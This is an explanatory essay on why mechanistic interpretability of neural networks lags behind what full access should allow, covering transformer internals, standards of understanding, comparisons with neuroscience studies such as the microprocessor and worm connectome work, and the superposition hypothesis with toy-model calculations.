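# Why neural network interpretability lags behind what should be possible

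## What can be recorded inside a neural network, and what it would mean to understand one

An artificial neural network is a program made of successive layers of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned during training. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers call this work "mechanistic" when it aims to describe the internal computation itself, and not only, say, which words of a question most affected the answer.

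Anyone who has a network's numbers can copy them, run the same input again with the same result, stop the calculation at any step, change a value and see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will. Yet nobody can say in full how a large language model arrives at its answers. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models and was interviewed for Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because all the numbers are visible but their meaning is still unknown. Unlike natural scientists, who look for mathematics that fits what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it does.

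### One sentence through a transformer

Most of this research now concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. Suppose such a model receives the unfinished sentence "The fourth Gospel was written by" and has to supply the next word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. From then on every token has its own running list of numbers, or vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that the final vector is a plain sum:

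final vector = embedding + everything the attention blocks added + everything the MLP blocks added

A last table of numbers, the unembedding, converts the final vector at "by" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are then converted into probabilities. In a well-trained model, "John" gets a high probability.

A neural network involves two kinds of number, weights and activations. Weights set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, and they vary from sentence to sentence and token to token.

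Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between tokens. The running vector at "by" starts with little beyond the word itself, so any information about "fourth" and "Gospel" has to come from earlier positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that each head's computation splits into two separable parts. The first computes what share to take from each token, A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x). The second determines what to copy from those tokens, W_O W_V x. Here x stands for the running vectors, the W's are tables of weights, and softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to one.

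The MLP block, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's residual stream vector and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron therefore has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds.

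Many recent models use a slightly more elaborate neuron, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, take as their object of study. It computes two weighted sums of the running vector, a "gate" and an "up" value, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the up value, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Researchers often describe the two signs separately, as the neuron's poles.

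The Gospel sentence is close to a real case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose weights are public. The neuron's negative pole adds the token "John" when the prompt asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. The same neuron adds "John" when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that make this neuron fire does not mention John, so a list of a neuron's triggers can leave out the most useful fact about it.

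The units also share the residual stream, which typically has only a quarter as many entries as a single MLP block has neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's entries a hundred to one. One could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every table of weights that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect the 500th entry to mean anything by itself. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which is one reason people have hoped to read networks neuron by neuron.

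### How the weights come about

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, which start out random. The program feeds the network a piece of text, compares the probabilities the network gives for the next token with the token that came next, and computes a penalty called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. If the right token is "John", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.05 has a loss of about 3. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and goes on to the next piece of text. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, over enormous quantities of text.

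Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and loss function, but they don't decide that a neuron in layer 28 will relate to the name John. They usually learn of such things, if at all, by looking for them after training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore describe networks as grown rather than built. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay, uses the same image and compares networks to steam engines, which people ran long before thermodynamics explained how they worked.

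Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the task sound easier than it is. A trained network may have no original to recover because, unlike a compiled program, it never had source code with named variables or an author who knew what each part was for.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a person's name being about to come. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a pattern of values across many units and need not line up with any single neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles, because researchers must posit both to explain what they observe. They also adopt three conditions for activations to represent a property.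 First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier could read it off. Second, the network must use that information, so that its performance drops if an experimenter removes it. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that if an experimenter copies in the relevant values from a different input, the network makes the corresponding mistake. A classifier alone tests only the first condition, because it can detect information that the network never uses.

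A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One hypothesis about why this happens, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. The definition says "seemingly" because a neuron can have the same effect on inputs that have nothing to do with each other. For example, one neuron fires for both a Gospel and a password cracker, and adds the same name each time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons with a single job depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as "one thing".

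A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit in language models involves what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. A head in one layer copies into each token's running vector information about the token just before it. A head in a later layer uses this to find an earlier place where the current token occurred, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If "Ana Petrov" appears early in a document, the circuit makes "Petrov" more likely the next time "Ana" comes up. Because the later head depends on the earlier one's output, the circuit needs at least two attention layers, and induction heads develop only in models that have them. Circuits can also run through neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, describes a procedure for tracing these circuits.

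Ablation means switching off a unit or direction and seeing how the output changes. It can show whether a neuron that is active when the model outputs "John" is necessary for that output, which a recording alone can't show. Tigges and colleagues used ablation on a large scale in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. At each pass through the model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Most of the activity at any one moment therefore contributes little to prediction on typical text. But the loss is an average, so it can rise only slightly even if the model fails badly on some rare kind of input.

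### Three standards of understanding

Whether full understanding of a network is "theoretically achievable" depends on what the phrase means, and people who disagree often mean different things by it.

The least demanding kind of understanding is a complete record of the computation for a given input, including every weight, activation and intermediate sum. Anyone who has a model's weights can already get this record, but an outsider who can only send questions to a company's model over the internet cannot. But the record is no easier to understand than the network. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A text of 500 tokens therefore produces more than 150 million neuron activations, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards.

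A second standard requires a predictive account that is much shorter than the record but still explains what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to this kind of compression. An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions and also predict positions nobody has measured. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match both the network's intermediate steps and its final outputs. One program might add numbers by carrying digits, and another by looking up answers in a stored table. The two programs agree on every sum in the table, so an account that confused them would pass any test limited to those sums but fail on sums outside the table.

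People want such an account largely because of what a model might do on new inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one of the field's original motives as the worry that a model will do something novel and harmful in a situation unlike its training data. A description that holds only on familiar text does little to address that worry.

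How detailed the account must be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model but useless for a guarantee. Some researchers have deliberately chosen less ambitious goals. In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on particular problems in making advanced AI go well.

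The hardest standard to meet is assurance that nothing important has been missed. Even a good account of a thousand neurons may not provide it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises this difficulty in the Hindustan Times article, which illustrates it with the deliberately silly example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Testing every prompt to rule out such cases is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens. The assurance would have to come from an argument about the mechanism that covers even combinations of parts nobody has yet seen acting together.

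No theorem guarantees that a given network has a predictive account or an assurance of completeness that people could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems is understandable to humans, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". They offer no argument that the principle is true and leave proof or refutation to later work. It could be false if networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but have no translation into human terms. The gap between what is possible and what researchers have achieved therefore depends on the goal. For the complete record, there is no gap. For the predictive account, researchers have had partial success and disagree about how much further it can go. An assurance of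 completeness is not in sight for any large model.

Researchers have proposed five explanations for why so much about neural networks is still not understood. The first, which shaped the field for years, is that networks pack many concepts into each neuron, so the neurons we can record are the wrong units to interpret. Cammarata and others now argue instead that the neurons were mostly readable and the early tools were poor. A third possibility is that the learned computation is too complex for any short summary to capture. A fourth is that training rewards correct predictions and never rewards a computation for being readable. Finally, too few people may have worked on the problem, with too little access to the largest models.

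## Why networks were expected to be easier to study than brains

Interpretability seems behind schedule partly because people compare it with neuroscience. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about brains from noisy recordings of a small share of the neurons, in animals that tire and die. People who study artificial networks have none of these difficulties. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the differences in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He wrote that he knew little about neuroscience but that his own job looked much easier. He urged interpretability researchers to exploit their advantages, because many brilliant neuroscientists had worked for decades and only begun to understand the brain.

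### Olah's list, set against neuroscience today

Olah's first reason is that researchers can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, limited mainly by computing power and storage. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons don't tire, and anyone who forgot to measure something can go back to exactly the same neurons and measure it.

Neuroscientists have become much better at recording neurons, but they are nowhere near recording all of a brain's activity. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since 2008. Electrodes now record several thousand neurons at once, compared with a few hundred then. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope, covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. But no method has captured the individual electrical pulses,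 or spikes, of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Olah also notes that even a connectome, the full map of connections between an animal's neurons, leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A network's weights supply both. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The team worked from images of more than 7,000 slices, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the current version has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 another collaboration published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the largest brain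 map to date. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 166,691 neurons, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* says it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. By contrast, anyone can download the complete weights of a much larger public language model in an afternoon.

Mapping wiring and activity together is harder still. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of "the impossible". *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, MICrONS, that came close. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, watching the cutting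 machine around the clock for 12 days, and spent six months imaging the slices with five electron microscopes. Software found more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other.

Even so, the record has large gaps. Bae and colleagues recorded only excitatory neurons, in 14 separate scans, so they never observed all 75,000 at once. The tracing software also makes mistakes, and after more than a million corrections, proofreaders had checked the axons, the long output fibres, of only 1,433 neurons. Still, a companion paper based on the data, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across the layers and visual areas studied.

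Olah also lists ease of intervention as an advantage. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on or off with light, but an experimenter can set any neuron in a network to any value or change a single weight. By 2021 researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and had blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy without damaging its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues had rewritten a large part of a vision network from scratch and inserted their version into the model.

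With a technique called feature visualization, researchers can even design an input for a particular neuron. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron fires strongly. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron is probably detecting more than ears or fur. The technique works better for images than for text, because text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted by tiny amounts.

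One advantage on the list, the small number of neurons to study, applies less to transformers. Image networks reuse the same neuron at every position in a picture, so InceptionV1, a vision model that Olah studied closely, has only about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early layers, few enough for a small team to examine one by one. He compares this with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Transformers also reuse their neurons, at every token, but even an early one like GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands.

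The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and can build on each other's findings. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and nobody else's animal has exactly that neuron. Olah adds that he is glad he doesn't have to weigh each experiment against an animal's suffering.

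Neuroscientists have started to build artificial networks partly to gain this kind of access. The MICrONS researchers trained one on recordings from the mouse, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how it predicts the neurons' responses to kinds of video it was not trained on. Researchers can then run experiments on the model that would be too long for a living mouse. Olah cautioned that a stimulus designed using such a model may contain things that excite the model's neurons but have no effect on the real ones.

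### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had already tested whether this kind of access leads to understanding. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, a close variant of which ran Atari's early video games. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and is accurate enough to run the original games.

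Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect connectome, a complete recording and the ability to disable any part. They also had a correct explanation to compare their results with, because people designed the chip and computer science students learn how it works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit combines the numbers using adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

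The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip only started the games up, because the simulator was too slow to play them for long and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for a player's input.

The first method was to look for structure in the wiring. An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections, and the types corresponded to real differences. Some transistors stored information in time with the chip's clock, for example, and others mostly inverted signals. But the chip's transistors are all physically the same kind, and nobody could tell from these groupings that the chip carries out instructions.

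Jonas and Kording then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining few hundred each mattered for only one or two of the games. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specific to that game, because transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and a game fails to start if it happens to need the missing one. Ablation in a neural network is the same experiment, and researchers can misinterpret its results in the same way.

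Next they measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the most recently displayed pixel, much as neuroscientists measure "tuning curves" for neurons in the visual system. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

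Analyzing many transistors together worked little better. Activity was almost uncorrelated between pairs of transistors but correlated across larger groups, as it is in neurons. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but on the chip these are by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers for Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

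Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders into six patterns over time. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was arguably their best result, since both signals are real and important. But they identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list they would have had six unlabelled curves, and even with it they learned little about how the chip processes information.

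Jonas and Kording are cautious about applying their results to brains, which are noisier than the chip, do far more in parallel and were not designed by a small team of engineers. They also concede that their experiment was narrow. They would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. An interpretability researcher can do something close to this by writing a thousand prompts that differ in only one respect. The study is therefore good evidence that complete data and standard analysis are not enough to understand a complex system, but weak evidence that someone who chose the inputs well and tested one hypothesis after another would fail.

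### The worm whose wiring is known

The transparent worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the closest biological case to the chip. Every animal has the same 302 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. Gerry Rubin, a graduate student in the laboratory where the work began, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team had bought a giant computer for the job. They took about two years to realise it was not powerful enough, and they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

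Forty years after the worm's wiring was mapped, researchers still cannot use the map to fully explain what the worm does. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that the original map had a major gap in the nerve cord. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models built on the wiring now reproduce particular behaviours. A recent one, described in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, covers a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The model is a success, but these neurons are only part of a very small nervous system.

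In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how much the wiring explains by stimulating neurons in the worm's head one at a time, every 30 seconds, and measuring how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical criterion, 1,310 of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, either directly or through neurons in between.

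Randi and colleagues then compared the responses with the predictions of a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but overall agreement was poor. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 when predictions are perfect. Here it was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. They next fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the data, without adding any connections missing from the map. Agreement improved but remained poor.

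Part of the reason is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid. In mutant worms that largely lack one form of this signalling, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, and sometimes changed sign. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, so the atlas may not describe worms behaving normally. The atlas still predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

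The worm shows that a wiring map alone isn't enough to understand a system. Researchers have much of the missing information for an artificial network, where they know the strength and sign of every connection and no signal travels outside the wiring. Jonas and Kording had complete information about the chip, so it is a better test than the worm of whether such information is enough.

### What brains offer that networks lack

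*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that brains must nevertheless be much easier to interpret than current networks. It imagines that aliens hand over a set of AI systems that nobody can copy, pause or rerun, and that researchers have only 1960s technology and up to ten crude electrodes per system. Few people would expect the researchers to find a spot in each system where an electric current acts as a reward. Yet James Olds and Peter Milner found such spots in rats' brains in 1953, and the essay reports that the method has worked in every vertebrate tested so far.

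Olds and Milner's result is impressive, but it showed how to influence a rat's behaviour, not how the rat's brain decides what to do. The essay itself describes a similar success in language models, in which researchers located neurons associated with facts such as Paris being the capital of France and could partly suppress or strengthen the model's use of those facts. According to the essay, publication bias and overselling also probably make the brain results look better than they are. Its explanations for why brains might be easier to study are still useful, because most of them concern structure that artificial networks don't have.

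Neurons differ in shape, chemistry and the genes they use, so a neuroscientist can sort them into types before knowing what any of them does. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* lists 4,179 cell types in the FlyWire brain, of which 3,166 hold up in a comparison with a second dataset. The sorting is imperfect, since connection strengths varied surprisingly between animals and one common type was almost twice as numerous in one dataset as in the other. But a researcher who learns something about one cell has a good idea which other cells to check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) notes that artificial networks lack this diversity. All the neurons in an MLP block apply the same formula, so researchers have to find any types by studying the weights or the activity.

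Location in a brain is informative too. Brain regions specialise to some extent, and neurons connect mostly to others nearby because long connections take up space and energy. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* predicts how the fly's network is laid out from a rule that connections become exponentially rarer with distance. In June 2026, another team published a connectome of a fly's brain together with its nerve cord. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, the team found that local circuits in the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub, control many of the fly's behaviours. A researcher studying the fly's legs can therefore begin with a small part of the map.

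A transformer's layers give it a rough order, but the neurons within a layer have no positions. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP block, along with their weights, does not change the model's outputs. A connection across the whole width of the model also uses no more resources than any other.

Evolution helps neuroscientists because related animals inherit similar brains. What Olds and Milner learned from rats also applied to other vertebrates, and a worm researcher can look for the same 302 neurons in another worm. But in two networks with the same design and different random starting weights, different neurons may do the same job. Neuron 447 detects cars for everyone who uses the same trained copy of InceptionV1, but that doesn't indicate what neuron 447 does in another model.

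Neuroscience also has a long head start, and some of its best work needed little data. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed how cells in the visual cortex might combine signals from simpler cells. A good hypothesis about a few cells helped them more than a complete recording helped Jonas and Kording. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes how their hypothetical diagrams inspired convolutional networks, the design behind InceptionV1, even though nobody had directly mapped the wiring.

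Networks remain the easier case in most other respects. Barrett, Morcos and Macke's *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* describes biological networks as substantially more complex than artificial ones. Neuroscientists can't be sure which biological details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues list supporting cells, individual proteins and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond as candidates. Researchers studying a transformer know that the model depends only on its weights and its input, so if an explanation fails, the missing part is somewhere in those numbers.

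### What access leaves undecided

The missing part may still be hard to find, because researchers can have a complete set of numbers and not know which questions to ask. *In Silico*, an article on computational models of the brain, asks how to design a complete survey of brain activity so that it leads to understanding. It argues that a full explanation has to identify the algorithm, describe how the circuitry carries it out, and give a simple account of the resulting patterns of activity. A recording provides data for this work but not the explanation itself. Jonas and Kording's data showed exactly which transistors each game needed, but that question was poorly suited to how the chip works.

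Researchers also need a way to tell when they are wrong. Jonas and Kording could reject the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor" because they knew how the chip worked, and they recommend trying methods on systems that are already understood before trusting them on brains. For most questions about a language model, researchers have no known answer to check against. They can test an explanation by intervening on the model, quickly and as often as they like, which is a great advantage over neuroscience. But they still have to decide which interventions would expose a false explanation.

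Before researchers can explain how a system works, they have to choose which units to describe it in. A useful description of a chip refers to registers and adders and hardly mentions individual transistors. Someone who knew only the transistors would have to discover that registers existed, then work out which transistors belonged to each one. In an artificial network, the neuron was the natural unit to start with. Researchers first seriously doubted that choice when they found neurons that seemed to respond to more than one kind of thing, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

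## The view that networks pack many concepts into each neuron

Neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, also occur in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because a network can make better predictions if it represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

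If the superposition hypothesis is right, a neuron is a poor unit for interpreting a network, much as a transistor is a poor unit for describing a chip. Better recordings of single neurons would not help. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability.

### A network with more features than units

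Nobody has the full list of features in a real network, so nobody can check directly whether they overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had invented. They then examined how the networks had stored those features.

Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero when it is absent and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The more often features are absent, the "sparser" they are. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h and then restore the original:

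h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column gives the feature's direction in the smaller space, so h is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction and adds an adjustable constant b, the bias. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training lowers the squared error, in which each feature counts in proportion to its importance I:

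L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by storing the most important features, one for each entry of h, and losing the rest. With the ReLU, training gives much the same result when features are often active. When features are rarely active, the network also stores extra ones in overlapping directions.

To see why, suppose a network has to store two equally important features in a single number, h. It could store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, or it could give them opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means feature 1, a negative h means feature 2, and the ReLU separates the two. This works perfectly unless both features are active at once, when they partly cancel.

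Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network ignores feature 2 and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If the features share, the expected loss is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. At p = 0.9, sharing is worse, with a loss of 0.27 against about 0.10 for ignoring feature 2. At p = 0.1, sharing is about nine times better, with a loss of 0.003 against 0.031. As features become rarer, the benefit of storing an extra one shrinks roughly in proportion to p, but the loss from confusing the two shrinks faster, in proportion to p². Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly at a certain sparsity, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

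The ReLU is essential to this trick. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the same case of two features in one dimension in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Any linear method of reading the features back leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

### Five features in two dimensions

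Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two numbers. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important an axis each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

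In an idealised version of the pentagon, the directions are arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart, and the bias is zero. When one feature is active at full strength, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two.

| Reading for feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 active, before ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
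| Only feature 1 active, after ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, before ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, after ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the result is nearly right. The ReLU removes the negative readings, leaving only the two leaks of 0.31. The trained network reduces these with a slightly negative bias and makes the arrows a little longer to compensate. A much more negative bias would remove the leaks, but it would also erase weakly active features.

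When features 1 and 3 are both active, the readings are badly wrong. Each of them gets a reading of 0.19 instead of 1, and feature 2, which is absent, gets the highest reading of all. But these errors add little to the average loss if features are seldom active together. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. When each is active on half of all inputs, the figure is 81%, so the pentagon would work very badly.

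Training also tends to arrange features so that harmful interference is rare. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to get directions that interfered with each other, whereas features that often occurred together got directions at right angles if there was room. If large models do the same, this would help explain why the things that activate a polysemantic neuron seem so unrelated, because features that rarely occur together can be combined with little harm to performance.

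Recording only one of the two stored numbers would be misleading. Suppose the first number measures position along the arrow for feature 1. All five features change it, so a value of 0.31 could mean that feature 2 or feature 5 is active, or that feature 1 is weakly active. A researcher would need the second number to tell these cases apart.

The two numbers in this example are arguably not neurons, because the choice of axes is arbitrary, as it is in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit. One had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. Each neuron served a single feature when features were often active, but several when features were rare enough, and the network then computed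 useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. So networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

At intermediate levels of sparsity, clean and mixed neurons coexisted, and the clean ones tended to represent the most important features. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, and the mixture is visible only in weaker activations. A researcher who labels a neuron from the inputs that activate it most would therefore miss the secondary features.

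### The case for superposition as the main obstacle

Language seems to meet the conditions for superposition very well. A language model stores information about an enormous number of things that rarely come up. Elhage and colleagues mention people with modest public profiles, including several of themselves, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of these people would almost never activate.

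A large network also has far more room for features than the pentagon. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold a great many features with very little leakage between any two.

Superposition would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to be sure that an explanation leaves out nothing important. Elhage and colleagues argue that the most promising way to show that a model will never do something is to list all of its features and check how they connect. The list of neurons would provide this if each neuron represented one feature, but researchers have no such list if features overlap. They also can't find one feature, subtract its direction and look for the next in what remains, because the subtraction removes part of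 the other features too.

Overlap also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. In the pentagon, feature 1 raises the reading for feature 2, so a diagram of the network would show a link between them even if they are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such links interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing circuits that hold generally.

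Elhage and colleagues found that superposition might also explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool a network. An attacker can slightly activate many features that each interfere with the one under attack. In the toy networks, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, since good explanations exist that don't involve it.

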